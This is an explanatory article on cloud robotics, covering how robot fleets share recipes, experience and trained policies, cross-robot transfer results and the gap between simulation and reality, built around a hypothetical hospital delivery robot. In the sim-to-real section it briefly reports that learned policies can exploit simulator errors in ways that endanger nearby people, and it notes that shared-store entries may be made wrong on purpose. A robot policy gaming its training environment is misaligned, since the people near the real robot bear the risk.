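# Cloud robotics: how robots share learned solutions and human corrections

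## What cloud robotics is and what the proposal claims

Cloud robotics is the design of robots that rely on a network for some of their computing power, stored data or program code. A self-contained robot can do only what its onboard sensors, processor and memory support, whereas a cloud-connected robot sends some of its sensor data to computers in a distant data centre or a nearby server room and acts partly on what comes back. *A Survey of Research on Cloud Robotics and Automation* (Kehoe, Patil, Abbeel and Goldberg, 2015) defines the field loosely, counting every system in which "not all sensing, computation, and memory is integrated into a standalone system". *Cloud robotics*, a topic page from the engineers' professional body IEEE, lists applications including warehouse fleets, self-driving cars, crop monitoring and hospital service robots.

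### Borrowed computers and shared lessons

A robot can use its network connection in two ways that are easily confused. The first is to run its computation on other machines, which doesn't require a second robot. BRETT, a robot at the University of California, Berkeley, that learned to fit LEGO bricks together, is a pure example. It hardly used its four onboard computers. Desktop machines in the laboratory processed its data and sent back commands. "We almost never compute on the robot," Pieter Abbeel, who worked on it, said in Communications of the ACM's *One Brain to Teach Them All*.

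The other use is sharing what robots have learned, which requires at least two robots. The same article describes a humanoid at Cornell University that learned to pick up and move cups. It shared some general facts about them, such as the best places to grasp them and which way up to set them down. A robot at Brown University, with different joints and a different kind of gripper, used those facts to place mugs in its own laboratory. The remote computer's main value was as a memory that both robots could reach, and its speed was less important.

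Both uses were present from the start, in a 2010 workshop talk on cloud-connected humanoid robots by James Kuffner, a roboticist then at Google. The idea of separating a robot's body from its high-level software was already old (he pointed to small humanoids built that way in Tokyo in the 1990s), but mobile data rates had risen more than two-thousandfold in ten years. In his slides, *Cloud-Enabled Humanoid Robots*, Kuffner (2010) argued that handing heavy computation to a data centre would give a robot cheaper and lighter hardware, longer battery life, and processor upgrades that nobody has to install on the machine. He also described a shared database of knowledge about the world and a "Skill / Behavior Database", a reusable library of behaviours matched to the situations a robot perceives and drawn from the history of all connected robots. The slides use the term "cloud-enabled" robots,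 but *Cloud Robotics and Automation* (Goldberg and Kehoe, 2013) credits Kuffner with the field's current name.

A 2015 survey by Kehoe and colleagues, with more than 150 references, grouped the work under four benefits: large libraries of images, maps and other data; computing on demand; collective robot learning, in which robots share trajectories, control policies and outcomes; and human computation, in which people help over the network with classification or error recovery. RoboEarth, a European project to build a common repository for robots, dates from the same period.

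The proposal descends from Kuffner's behaviour library. It depends on the second use of the network, and borrowed computing power matters mainly because it makes the proposal practical.

### A bed in the corridor

In a hypothetical case, a wheeled robot is carrying medicines from a hospital pharmacy to a ward when it finds a bed blocking the corridor. It can wait, take a detour, push the bed aside or ask a member of staff. None of these is right every time. The bed may be empty and due to move in a minute, or it may hold a patient attached to a drip. The detour may add two minutes, or it may lead through a ward closed for infection. A nurse could settle the matter in seconds but would have to interrupt other work.

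A robot's observation is the information it has to act on, such as camera images, distance readings from a laser scanner, reports from its own wheels, and perhaps a written instruction. The observation never includes the full state. For example, it leaves out whether the bed's brakes are on, unless the pedal happens to be in a camera's view. The action is what the robot does next, and the word can refer to anything from a wheel speed for the next fraction of a second to "turn back and go round".

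A policy is the program, now usually a neural network, that turns what a robot observes into what it does next. In *Toward Unified Robot Learning*, Mehta, Hazarika and colleagues (2026) write it as π(a | h, c), the probability that the robot takes action a given the history h of its observations and actions so far and a context c, such as an instruction or a picture of the goal. The history matters because one image cannot show whether the bed has been there for ten seconds or ten minutes, and the right action may depend on that. Many recent policies predict a short sequence of future actions at once, while older ones chose a single action before the robot observed again.

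A trajectory is the recorded sequence of observations and actions from one attempt at a task. The delivery robot's trajectory would include its approach, its stop, the forty seconds of waiting, its turn and the longer route. Robots can learn from a trajectory when the outcome is recorded with it, for example, that the delivery arrived six minutes late and the robot touched nobody.

Policies learn in two main ways. In imitation learning, people demonstrate, often by steering the robot themselves, and training makes the demonstrated actions more probable in the circumstances in which the demonstrators chose them. In symbols, it raises the average of log π(a* | h, c), where a* is the action a person took. Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrator. The robot tries things, a scoring rule turns each result into a number called the reward, and training pushes up the total that the policy can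 expect:

J(π) = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …]

E is the average over the trajectories the policy produces, and γ is a discount factor, usually a little below one, that makes later rewards count for less. A hospital might reward a robot for making a delivery and penalise it for touching a bed.

Mehta and colleagues stress that those trajectories depend on the policy and on the world it acts in. It therefore matters who collected the data and where. Online reinforcement learning improves a policy through its own new attempts, while offline reinforcement learning trains it on a fixed set of records that another policy produced. Offline learning suits a shared store well because the robot that learns need not be the robot that acted. In a corridor full of patients, online learning would expose people to the robot's failed attempts, and avoiding this is a large part of the appeal of practising in simulation.

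A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a large neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Developers usually start with a model already trained on images and text, then train it further on robot trajectories. *World Model for Robot Learning*, a 2026 survey, credits RT-2, OpenVLA and π0 with starting this line of work. The approach is attractive because the network starts with broad knowledge of ordinary things. For example, it may have been trained on ten thousand pictures of hospital beds before it controls a robot.

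### What has to stay on the robot

Large neural networks strain a robot's processor and battery, so there is reason to run them elsewhere. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026) measured response times and found that a powerful server reached over a wireless link returned actions up to about three times faster than a processor built into the robot, including network time. The paper also cites earlier work in which running the model on board cut battery life by as much as 45%.

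The gain is not always so large. The *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* (2026) describes the closest test to the delivery robot's situation, in which developers ran their robot navigation model both on a remote server and on board the robot. The robot had its answer in 196 milliseconds on average with the remote model and 204 with the on-board one. But the remote response times varied more and were occasionally very long, and the developers judged the on-board version more reliable for tasks such as following a moving target.

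*Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (2026) addresses the problem that the cloud's reply describes the scene when the camera took the picture, but the robot acts on it later. The robot can wait for a newer reply and make fewer decisions per second, or act on the old one and risk steering by an outdated view of the corridor. A robot moving at one metre a second travels about twenty centimetres during a 200-millisecond exchange, which matters if a patient has just stepped out from behind the bed.

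A robot does many jobs at once, and some tolerate more delay than others. The university textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small drone, which might refresh its three-dimensional map twice a second, plan its path ten times a second, look for objects thirty times a second and adjust its flight two hundred times a second. A distant computer could supply the map but not the flight adjustments.

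Delay is an especially clear problem for walking robots because they can fall over. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with a simulated humanoid whose controller ran entirely on a remote server. The robot could walk only if the delay stayed within 3 milliseconds, and could balance while standing only if it stayed within 40. When the experimenters moved the time-critical corrections onto the robot and left the slower calculations on the server, the limits rose to 25 milliseconds for walking and 90 for standing.

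A wheeled delivery robot can handle a dropped link more easily, since it can brake and stand still. It still needs its own obstacle detection, brakes and a simpler policy to fall back on. IEEE describes the usual division of work, in which reactions that protect people stay on the robot, a nearby server handles perception and local planning, and the distant cloud handles training and coordinates the fleet. This division suits the blocked corridor. The robot must stop short of the bed without waiting for a network, but it can take several seconds to decide what to do next, which is long enough to consult a store of past cases if the connection is up. If the connection is down, the robot has to decide using whatever it last downloaded.

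### How a lesson travels

Suppose the robot waits, and the bed does not move. After four minutes, a porter takes over the controls and steers the robot back to a side passage. An engineer would call this an intervention, which means that a human takes control of a robot or stops it while it works. The robot completes its delivery and uploads the trajectory, the outcome and when the porter stepped in.

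The remote system can then change in one of two ways. The shared store, which is the remote collection of recipes, recorded experience or trained policies that the robots write to and read from, may gain an entry recording that this route worked in this sort of blockage. Or the developers may add the trajectory to their training data and produce a new version of the policy. Developers can read, edit or delete an entry, but removing the influence of the same record from a neural network trained on it is much harder, because that influence is spread across a great many numbers.

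The change then goes back to the fleet, the group of robots that share a policy, a data store or both. Robots may query the store when they need it, or download a new policy while they charge. The next robot to encounter a bed in a corridor behaves a little differently and uploads its own record, which starts the process again.

A small version of this loop existed by 2013. Goldberg and Kehoe describe a robot that photographed an object and sent the picture to Google's object-recognition service. The service returned a list of candidate objects, each with a three-dimensional model and grasps worked out in advance. The robot compared the models with its depth sensor's measurements to select one, then chose the feasible grasp with the highest probability of success. The result of the attempt was then used to update the models in the cloud. According to Communications of the ACM, Google's self-driving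 cars were by then sharing lessons on a larger scale, so once one car had learned to get through an intersection, the others had too. Goldberg and Kehoe also imagined robots that detect their own errors and ask people in remote call centres for guidance.

Two kinds of message travel round such a loop, and they stay useful for different lengths of time. In the hospital, "there is a bed across the east corridor" is useful for a few minutes and then false, while "ask before moving a bed with someone in it" should stay useful. Nguyen and colleagues describe a factory scenario with both kinds. A robot that finds a pallet blocking an aisle immediately notifies the robots whose routes pass that way, while larger updates to the robots' skills go out between shifts. One robot also finds a way of turning its wrist that reliably seats an awkward clip. After validation, the correction enters the whole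 fleet's policy, adapted for units with different hands.

### The proposal and its eight premises

The proposal extends this loop by giving the fleet a shared store of solutions, some from situations that robots have met and others worked out in advance in simulation. A robot in difficulty would search the store for similar cases, exclude any action outside its permitted set (the actions it is allowed to take in that situation) and choose the best of the rest. Human corrections would also go into the store, so a porter's correction of one robot would change what every robot in the fleet does the next day. A correction is any human signal that the robot should have acted differently, such as grabbing the controls, speaking an instruction or editing a rule.

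The conclusion is that robots connected in this way would act better and do less harm than the same robots each learning alone. This conclusion follows only if eight assumptions are true.

1. Lessons can take a form that other robots can use. The delivery robot's trajectory consists of images from its own camera height and commands to its own wheels. A robot with another embodiment, that is, another body with its own joints, sensors and grippers, cannot simply replay it.

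2. Solutions found in simulation hold in the world. A simulated bed rolls the way its programmer's figures for weight and friction make it roll.

3. A robot can tell which past case fits, and when none does. From knee height an empty bed and an occupied one may look much the same. A search for the nearest match will also return something even when nothing in the store is near.

4. People can state which actions are permitted, and the robot can check an action against that statement before taking it. "Never push an occupied bed" is easy to write down. Applying it means establishing that the bed is empty.

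5. A correction applies to the cases it was meant for and to no others. A nurse who calls out "leave that alone" may mean this bed, or any bed with a patient in it, or every bed in the building.

6. Sending lessons to all units prevents more harm than wrong lessons cause. The same channel that spares a hundred robots a mistake can hand the mistake to all of them overnight.

7. The operators can keep the store accurate and private. Entries may be wrong by accident or because somebody wanted them wrong, and a robot that records hospital corridors also records patients.

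8. Someone legitimately sets the rules and answers for the results. The hospital, the manufacturer, the company that runs the store and the nurse in the corridor may all give the robot instructions, and they may disagree about the bed.

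## What robots can share with one another

Robots can share lessons in three forms that other robots can use. An explicit recipe is knowledge that people can read, such as a map, a model of an object, or a task plan with an instruction to turn back if a bed has blocked the corridor for four minutes. Raw experience consists of trajectories stored with their outcomes. A trained policy is stored as a file of numbers, called weights, that engineers copy from one robot to another.

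A written task plan may take up a few kilobytes. Recorded experience takes up far more, because most of it is video. A modest camera recording 640 by 480 pixels thirty times a second produces about ten gigabytes of uncompressed images during a six-minute delivery, and every further delivery adds more. A policy network with three billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up six gigabytes whether it learned from a thousand trajectories or a million. That is still a lot to send to a working robot, and Nguyen and colleagues point out that exchanging learned policies can take far more data than exchanging ordinary messages about a task. Engineers can also merge policies that robots trained separately, without pooling the raw data.

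The three forms also differ in how easily people can inspect and correct them, and in how closely they depend on one robot's body.

| | Recipe | Raw experience | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability | People can read it | People can watch the video, but nothing in it spells out the lesson | People cannot read the lesson in the weights |
| Size | Small for a task plan, larger for maps and 3D models | Large, and grows with every attempt | Large, but fixed |
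| Correcting one entry | Edit or delete it | Delete the record, then retrain any policy that learned from it | Retrain, then test again, because other behaviour may have changed |
| Use by a different embodiment | Works if the other robot has the skills that the recipe names | Needs converting to the other robot's cameras and controls | Usually needs a shared way of writing actions, training on several bodies, or adaptation |

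### RoboEarth's recipes

The EU-funded RoboEarth project aimed to store knowledge that did not depend on any one robot's hardware. *A World Wide Web for Robots* (Waibel, Beetz and colleagues, 2011) explained it with a scenario close to the delivery robot's. One hospital robot has a program for bringing a patient a drink. As it works, it records where it found the bottle, how well its map matched the room and which attempts succeeded. If it gets stuck, it asks a person and stores the answer. Later, a second robot that has never served a drink downloads these records and uses them as a starting point.

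The database stored three-dimensional models, images and sizes of objects, along with the place and time at which a robot last saw each one. It also stored maps of environments and instructions for tasks, which the engineers called action recipes. The recipes were written in a standard web language that describes things and their relations precisely enough for software to reason about them. The recipe for serving a drink was to drive within reach of the bottle, grasp it, drive to the bed and hand the bottle over. Grasping the bottle had its own recipe, with steps for opening the gripper, reaching, closing the gripper and lifting.

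Every recipe was ultimately made up of skills, such as "move to" or "grasp". The recipe named each skill, but each robot's engineers had to supply the program for it, which ran on the robot. A robot that could slide sideways and one that had to turn first could therefore follow the same recipe, each using its own program for "move to".

Carrying out a recipe took four steps:

1. A reasoning program on the server checked that the robot had everything the recipe required. It compared the recipe's list of skills and object models with a description of the robot's own skills and sensors.
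2. The same program found an order for the actions that satisfied the recipe's constraints, so that the robot would grasp the bottle before trying to hand it over.
3. The robot linked the words in the recipe to things it could detect. "Bottle" had to become a particular bottle on a particular cupboard.
4. The robot carried out the actions, monitored its progress, and asked a person about any problem it could not resolve.

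The engineers also planned for recipes with branches. A robot with a dexterous hand would pick up the bottle itself, while a robot with only a tray would need somebody to place the bottle on the tray. All of this concerned ability rather than permission, so a robot strong enough to push an occupied bed would have passed the check for a recipe that involved pushing one.

The first of the team's three demonstrations used a maze of 48 one-metre squares and football-playing robots from universities in Stuttgart and Eindhoven. The robots had different numbers of wheels and incompatible software, but all of them could move one metre in any of four directions and detect a blocked square. A shared table held an action value for each move from each square, which is an estimate of how well things will go if the robot makes that move. The first robot wandered at random until it reached the goal, then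 updated the table and uploaded it. Each later robot downloaded the table, used it to choose its moves and uploaded an improved version, until all of them could take the shortest route.

In the second demonstration, a robot in a mock hospital room started with no knowledge of the room or the task. When told to serve a drink, it downloaded the recipe for the task, a map, and models of the bed, the cupboard and the bottle, and served the drink. Because the bed's size was stored, the robot could detect one side of the bed and work out how much floor the rest covered.

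The third demonstration used two different robot arms. One had precise sensors and learned how a cupboard door swings, then uploaded the door's radius and the position of its hinge. The other had poorer sensors, but it downloaded those figures, used them to calculate a movement and opened the door. The three demonstrations are evidence that robots could share knowledge in this way, but Waibel and colleagues give no success rates or numbers of trials to show how reliably they could do it.

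The two arms at the cupboard shared a fact about the door rather than a movement, and the second arm used that fact to work out its own movement. In Robohub's *Robot learning in the cloud* (2013), Markus Waibel wrote that different robots had successfully exchanged maps, object models and models of how doors and drawers open, but that raw trajectories and the settings of sensors and motors were often too specific to one machine. RoboEarth also produced Rapyuta, a cloud platform that ran robots' computations on remote machines. Rapyuta is more an example of borrowed computing power than of shared lessons.

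### RoboBrain, Google's patent and the limits of written knowledge

Other groups had similar plans. *RoboBrain* (2014) presented a "knowledge engine" for robots built on a graph, a structure that links items by their relations. Its funders included the research offices of the US Army and Navy, the National Science Foundation, Google and Qualcomm.

Google had applied for a patent on its own version in 2012, with Kuffner among the inventors. *Shared robot knowledge base for use with cloud computing system* (Hickman, Kuffner and colleagues, 2014) describes a robot that encounters an object and sends a remote store a picture, a name or the reading from an electronic tag. The store returns instructions for handling the object, perhaps with its weight and size, which the manufacturer may have supplied. The robot follows the instructions and sends back feedback, and the store revises its entry.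 The next robot that looks up an object of that type receives the revised version. If the store has no entry, it creates one, has the robot collect images and a location, and generates instructions from those it holds for other objects.

One claim in the patent covers feedback based on a human's coaching of the robot, so a central part of the proposal, that a person's correction of one robot should reach the others, was in print by January 2014. The claims are narrower than the title suggests, because they involve objects that a robot can also control by sending commands over a communications link. That might include a motorised hospital bed with a network connection, but not an ordinary bed. The patent does not show that anyone used the method or that it worked well.

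Later large projects have mostly shared experience and policies instead, and RoboEarth's design suggests some reasons. A recipe can include grasping a bottle as a step, but somebody must already have programmed the grasping skill, which is often the hard part. People also have to agree on names and formats. Waibel and colleagues described the lack of standard interfaces to robot hardware as a continuing problem for the field. They also considered how robots could learn links between facts an open research question, for example that a bottle is more likely to be on a cupboard than on the floor.

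Waibel himself did not expect written knowledge to be enough. In his Robohub article, he called human environments "too nuanced and complicated to be summarized within a limited set of specifications" and concluded that robots would probably need some form of collective learning. A policy trained on camera images can pick up details that nobody thought to write down, but nobody can then look those details up.

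### Google's pooled practice in 2016

*How Robots Can Acquire New Skills from Their Shared Experience* (Levine, Lillicrap and Kalakrishnan, 2016) describes three experiments in which robot arms practised a skill and pooled their attempts. The experiments are ten years old and the skills were simple, but one experiment is still useful because it measured how much faster several robots learned than a single robot.

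In that experiment, Gu, Holly and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation with Asynchronous Off-Policy Updates*, had arms with seven joints learn by trial and error, without any human demonstration. Each arm held a copy of a neural network that estimated action values. Twenty times a second, it took the action with the highest estimate, plus some random variation so that it would try new things. It then sent a central server a record of the state s, the action a, the reward r and the next state s′. The server trained the network on records from all the arms, moving its estimate Q(s, a) towards a target:

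y = r + γQ(s′, a′)

Here a′ is the action that looks best in the next state, and γ is the discount factor. The target is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of acting well from the next state onward. Each arm downloaded the newest network at the start of each attempt.

The formula does not depend on which arm produced the record, so one arm could learn from another's mistakes as readily as from its own. The robots in RoboEarth's maze had used the same basic method, Q-learning, but with a table. Their table needed only 192 numbers, one for each of four moves from each of 48 squares. A table cannot list every position of an arm whose seven joints can each take any angle within their range, so Gu and colleagues used a network.

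In the reaching task, an arm had to bring its hand within ten centimetres of a randomly chosen point. Two or four arms learned considerably faster than one and ended up with a better policy, but four had little advantage over two.

Opening the door was harder, as an arm had to hook the handle and pull while a sensor on the door measured its angle. With two arms practising, the policy took about 2.5 hours to learn and then opened the door in 20 consecutive test attempts. One arm alone needed well over four hours to reach the same success rate. Two arms working for 2.5 hours add up to five hours of practice, so using a second arm clearly shortened the wait but may not have reduced the total practice needed.

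During practice, Gu and colleagues also capped the speed and range of each joint and kept the hand inside an imaginary sphere. These limits were enough when the arm touched nothing, but tasks involving contact needed further safety rules.

Pooling experience can also help robots learn a skill that works in more situations. *Collective Robot Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Asynchronous Guided Policy Search* (Yahya, Li and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment with four robots, each practising on a door that differed from the others in position and appearance. A person first guided each robot by hand through the movement. Each robot then practised and improved a simple controller for its own door, while central computers trained a single network to use camera images to reproduce the actions of all the controllers. A robot could update its controller in seconds, whereas training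 the network could take hours, so separating the two jobs let the robots keep practising. According to Levine and colleagues, the robots learned the skill in a couple of hours, and the final policy opened a door with a handle that none of them had seen before.

In the remaining experiment, the arms pushed household objects around in a bin and jointly trained a network to predict what the camera would see after a given movement. A user could click on an object and then a destination, and the robot used the predictions to choose how to push it there.

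All the arms that shared experience were nearly identical, so no one had to convert one robot's experience for use by another. Gu and colleagues still thought that small physical differences between the robots might explain some of the gap between their real and simulated results. Developers have since trained on far larger groups, including one of 96 robots of the same model.

### Why commands do not carry over between bodies

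A joint command has a useful meaning only for the arm it was recorded on. Suppose a simple arm moves in a flat plane and has two segments, of lengths L₁ and L₂. If the first joint is at angle θ₁ and the second at θ₂, its hand is at:

x = L₁ cos θ₁ + L₂ cos(θ₁ + θ₂)

y = L₁ sin θ₁ + L₂ sin(θ₁ + θ₂)

The same joint angles can put the hands of two robot arms in different places. With the joints at 0 and 90 degrees, an arm with two 30-centimetre segments puts its hand 30 centimetres forward and 30 to the side. An arm with segments of 40 and 20 centimetres puts its hand 40 centimetres forward and 20 to the side, about 14 centimetres away from the first arm's position. If the first arm was reaching for a door handle, the second would miss it. If one arm has six joints and the other has seven, a command for one has the wrong number of angles for the other. Wheeled robots have the same problem, since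 one turn of a large wheel carries a robot farther than one turn of a small wheel.

Engineers can avoid part of this problem by recording where the gripper went instead of how the joints moved. The second robot's software then calculates the joint angles that would put its gripper in the same place. This still leaves differences in reach, hands and camera views.

O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues (2023), in *Open X-Embodiment*, used this approach to combine 60 existing datasets from 34 laboratories into a common collection of robot experience. The collection has more than a million trajectories from 22 kinds of robot, including single arms, two-armed robots and four-legged ones. To train on it, they wrote each action as seven numbers: three for the gripper's position, three for its orientation and one for how far it was open. They also chose one camera view from each dataset.

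The match was rough because laboratories had measured positions from different reference points, and some had recorded speeds instead of positions. O'Neill and colleagues left these differences in place, so the same seven numbers could produce very different movements on different robots. The collection was also uneven. Most of its skills involved picking things up and putting them down, and arms made by Franka were the most common.

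O'Neill and colleagues trained two existing network designs on data from nine kinds of robot arm and named the resulting models RT-X. They reported that RT-X could outperform policies trained only on data from the robot and setting being tested. This was an important early sign that a robot can benefit from other robots' experience, even with little alignment between the datasets. It is a weaker claim than saying a robot can do a task that only a different robot has practised.

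Later work has tried to improve the alignment. *Cross-Embodiment Transfer via Behavior-Aligned Representations* (2026) describes how some developers train a single network that must learn to handle the differences between bodies, while others share most of the network and give each body its own output stage. Mehta and colleagues list further options, including editing the camera images and predicting how the object should move instead of copying the robot's actions. Predicting the object's movement is similar to RoboEarth's approach to the cupboard door, where the arms shared the door's path and each found its own way to follow it.

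### Transfer between different robots in 2025 and 2026

Google DeepMind tested whether robots could take over each other's tasks in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025). The model is a VLA that controls three robots with the same weights: ALOHA, a two-armed tabletop robot; a pair of Franka arms; and Apollo, a humanoid made by Apptronik. Its developers used a training method called Motion Transfer, which is meant to align data from different robot bodies, but they describe it only in outline.

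They chose tasks for which the training data came from a different robot:

- ALOHA's own data came mostly from work on a tabletop. It attempted ten tasks from the Franka data, many of them at an upright panel, such as hanging up a roll of tape, taking down a brush and unplugging a cable.
- The Franka arms attempted eleven tasks from the ALOHA and Apollo data, including opening a drawer by its knob. Some of the eleven were easier packing tasks, which the developers added to see whether transfer would help there too.
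- Apollo attempted seven tasks from the ALOHA data, such as pushing a door sideways and wiping a pear with a towel.

Models trained on a single robot's data did poorly. The model trained on data from all three robots with Motion Transfer did much better and fully completed some tasks. The developers reported complete successes separately because their main score gives partial credit. An arm that carried a belt to its hook, tried to hang it and failed could still score 0.9 out of 1.

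The benefit depended on how much data a robot already had. ALOHA had plenty, and adding other robots' data helped it little until the developers also used Motion Transfer. Apollo had the least and gained the most from the added data, but Motion Transfer contributed less. The developers suggest that Motion Transfer's alignment may work less well when robots' bodies differ as much as Apollo, a humanoid, differs from the other two.

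Google DeepMind ran these tests itself, on tasks it had selected. It alternated the competing models on the same physical robot, which reduces the chance that a difference between machines or a change in the lighting favours one model. The receiving robots had their own training data from other tasks, so the results cover only new tasks on kinds of robot the model had been trained on. A hospital could not use these results to predict what would happen if it connected a kind of robot the model had never controlled.

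Google DeepMind trained the previous version, *Gemini Robotics* (2025), on actions from the ALOHA 2 robot, then adapted it to a pair of Franka arms with a small amount of data from those arms. The adapted model succeeded in 63% of attempts on average. It did about as well as, or slightly better than, a policy trained for a single task when the tasks were familiar. Its advantage was much larger when the developers changed the look of the scene, the starting conditions or the shapes of the objects. Much of what carried over seems to have been an ability to cope with variation.

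*VLMs are Native Action Models* (2026) reports that a model trained on data from a six-joint UR3 arm worked almost as well on a seven-joint Flexiv arm. The model expressed actions as gripper positions and orientations and used no external camera. The UR3 succeeded in 63.9% of attempts across six tasks and the Flexiv in 62.2%. Their success rates differed by no more than about three percentage points on any task. This is encouraging for hospitals or factories that own similar arms from different manufacturers. But the scenes stayed the same, and replacing one tabletop arm with another is a small change in hardware.

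Another approach doesn't need the other robot's commands. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) describes DreamZero, a network that predicts both the next camera images and the robot's actions. Its developers trained it on video and actions from an AgiBot robot, then added 10 to 20 minutes of video, but no commands, from a different robot, a YAM. On tasks it had not been trained on, the AgiBot got 55.4% of the way to completion on average. With video of people instead of the YAM, the figure was 54.3%. Both figures have a standard error of about ten points, which is too large to show whether one kind of video helped more than the other.

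The developers report that adding the video consistently improved performance, though they call the success rates moderate. If video of a person helps about as much as video of a robot, the network is probably learning how objects behave and what the task should look like, rather than much about any particular arm. That would fit RoboEarth's experience fifteen years earlier, when robots could easily share facts about objects but could not use each other's movements.

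### How far the first premise holds

There is good evidence that robots of the same model can share what they learn. They can pool trajectories and run the same policy, and two or more robots can learn a skill faster than one. They can also exchange maps and recipes if they have the same skills installed.

What robots of different models can share depends on the lesson. They have shared maps, object models and information about how a door swings since 2011. Gripper movements have transferred between similar arms with little loss in at least one test, and between less similar robots when training covered both. Raw joint and wheel commands must be converted before a robot with a different body can use them. Mehta and colleagues expect transfer to be especially difficult between a gripper and a many-fingered hand, or between a fixed arm and an arm on a moving base.

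Some parts of the delivery robot's lesson from the corridor are useful to more robots than others. The side passage is a fact about the building that any robot able to read the map can use. The decision to turn back after four minutes can be written into a recipe. Some recent systems would not need engineers to write the steps. *Gemini Robotics 1.5*, for example, uses one model to break a job into instructions in ordinary language and another to turn each instruction into movement. The recorded wheel speeds are useful mainly to robots of the same model, but other robots hardly need them because they have their own software for driving along a passage.

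None of these experiments tested whether robots can share a judgement such as when to interrupt a nurse. Nearly all the recent ones involved robot arms handling objects, and their success rates were often well below what a hospital would accept.

A lesson can also be wrong for the robot that receives it, even if it arrives in a usable form. The side passage may be wide enough for the robot that first used it but too narrow for a bulkier model that carries linen. RoboEarth's check of abilities could have caught this only if somebody had added a minimum width to the recipe.

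## Whether solutions found in simulation hold in the world

A robot can record a lesson only after it has encountered the situation. The proposal would avoid this limit by filling much of the shared store in advance with solutions from a simulator, a program that calculates how objects move when a robot acts and what its sensors would detect.

Real experience is slow and laborious to collect. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, explains that recording a person steering a robot through a task takes up a robot and an operator for every hour of data, and only some of the recordings are useful. Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, put the largest dataset of such recordings at about one year, compared with the roughly 100,000 years a person would need to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language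 model.

Simulated experience takes little more than computing time to produce. Modern simulators can run thousands of robots at once, faster than real time (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, 2025). Engineers can also restart a case from exactly the same position, which makes it easier to compare two solutions fairly.

Simulators can also include events that nobody would stage. They could run ten thousand trials of a robot pushing a bed with a patient attached to a drip, an experiment no hospital would allow with a real patient.

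### Where the gap comes from

The sim-to-real gap is the loss of performance when a physical robot runs behaviour learned in simulation. Aljalbout and colleagues call this the performance gap, and separate it from the reality gap, which is the set of differences between the simulator and the world. They define the performance gap for a policy π as:

G(π) = |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|

J is again the policy's expected total reward, first in the simulator and then in the world. A simulator can contain many errors without creating a performance gap. For example, an error in the bed's weight does not affect a robot that drives round the bed.

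Contact between objects is a major source of error in simulation. When two real surfaces meet, the materials deform, friction changes with speed, and the surfaces may stick, slip or separate. To save computing time, simulators often model contact at single points with simplified friction. They also use values for weight and friction that are hard to measure and may change as parts wear.

Most robot simulators model objects as perfectly rigid, which poorly describes a mattress or a drip tube. Simulated sensors may lack the noise and delays of real ones. Simulated people usually move in set patterns and have a few basic reactions, whereas a real nurse might stop, wave the robot through or move the bed herself.

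Training can make these errors matter more, because it favours whatever scores well in the simulator. If the simulated bed slides sideways too easily, a policy may learn to nudge it at one corner. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that policies which exploit a simulator's errors may endanger people near the real robot.

### Training on many simulated worlds

Domain randomisation is a common way to reduce the gap. Engineers vary the simulator's settings between attempts, so that a policy cannot do well by depending on one particular value. Let ξ stand for one combination of settings, such as the bed's weight, the friction of its wheels and the brightness of the lights. Training then looks for the policy π with the highest average reward over all the combinations:

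maximise E_ξ[J_ξ(π)]

In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained a network to locate objects using only simulated images with random, unrealistic textures. It was accurate to 1.5 centimetres in the real world. They reasoned that, with enough variation in training, the network might treat the real world as one more variation.

Engineers can vary the physics in the same way. As *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) explains, they usually first match the simulator to the real equipment as closely as they can, so that the variations they add are likely to cover real conditions. A policy with a memory of recent observations can also adapt during an attempt. It might push gently at first, then adjust its force to how the bed responds.

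The method has limits that matter in a hospital. A policy with a high average reward can still fail badly in a few combinations of conditions, which might include those where a patient is in the bed. Engineers also cannot vary something the simulator leaves out. If it has no drip tubes, varying the bed's weight will not teach the robot to avoid pulling on them.

Joint training, or co-training, combines simulated and real records. *HyperSim* (2026) gives the formula for imitation learning:

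L = αL_sim + (1 − α)L_real

L_sim and L_real measure how poorly the policy reproduces the demonstrated actions in the simulated and real data, and training adjusts the policy to reduce L. α is the probability of drawing a training example from the simulated data, so at α = 1 the policy learns from simulation alone. Developers may set α only slightly below 1, since they often have far more simulated data than real data.

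*Sim-and-Real Co-Training* (2025) found that adding simulated data to real training data improved the performance of a robot arm and a humanoid on real tasks by an average of 38%. Performance improved even when the simulated data differed noticeably from the real data. This is good evidence that imperfect simulations are useful for training, provided they are combined with some real data.

### Dex-Net's library of simulated grasps

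Dex-Net, from the University of California, Berkeley, is an early example of a large store of precomputed solutions. The first version held more than 10,000 three-dimensional object models and 2.5 million grasps, each with an estimated probability of holding the object securely. According to Berkeley AUTOLAB's *Dex-Net* project page, the team ran up to 1,500 virtual machines at once on Google's cloud for the calculations. Kuffner was one of the researchers.

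Mahler, Liang and colleagues (2017) used such a library to train a neural network in *Dex-Net 2.0*. They placed 1,500 object models on a simulated table in random positions and calculated how well a two-fingered gripper would hold each object at different points. They varied the friction and the positions of the object and camera, and added noise to the simulated depth images. This produced 6.7 million examples. The network learned to estimate, from a depth image, the probability that a given grasp would succeed, and the robot used the grasp with the highest estimate.

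The team tested the network in more than 1,000 attempts on a real robot. It succeeded in 93% of attempts on eight awkwardly shaped objects from its training. On 40 household objects that were new to it, the network rated 69 grasps as reliable, and 68 of them worked. That precision of 99% measures how reliable the network's highly rated grasps are, but not how often it can find one.

Mahler and colleagues also tried using the library directly, with the robot recognising the object, matching it to a stored model and looking up the best grasp. The neural network was three times faster than this method.

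Dex-Net 4.0 used five million simulated images to train policies for a gripper and a suction cup. A robot with both could clear bins of up to 25 unfamiliar objects with more than 95% reliability, at over 300 picks an hour. This is strong evidence that solutions learned in simulation can work in the world. But the task suited simulation because most of the objects were rigid and a failed grasp usually did no harm.

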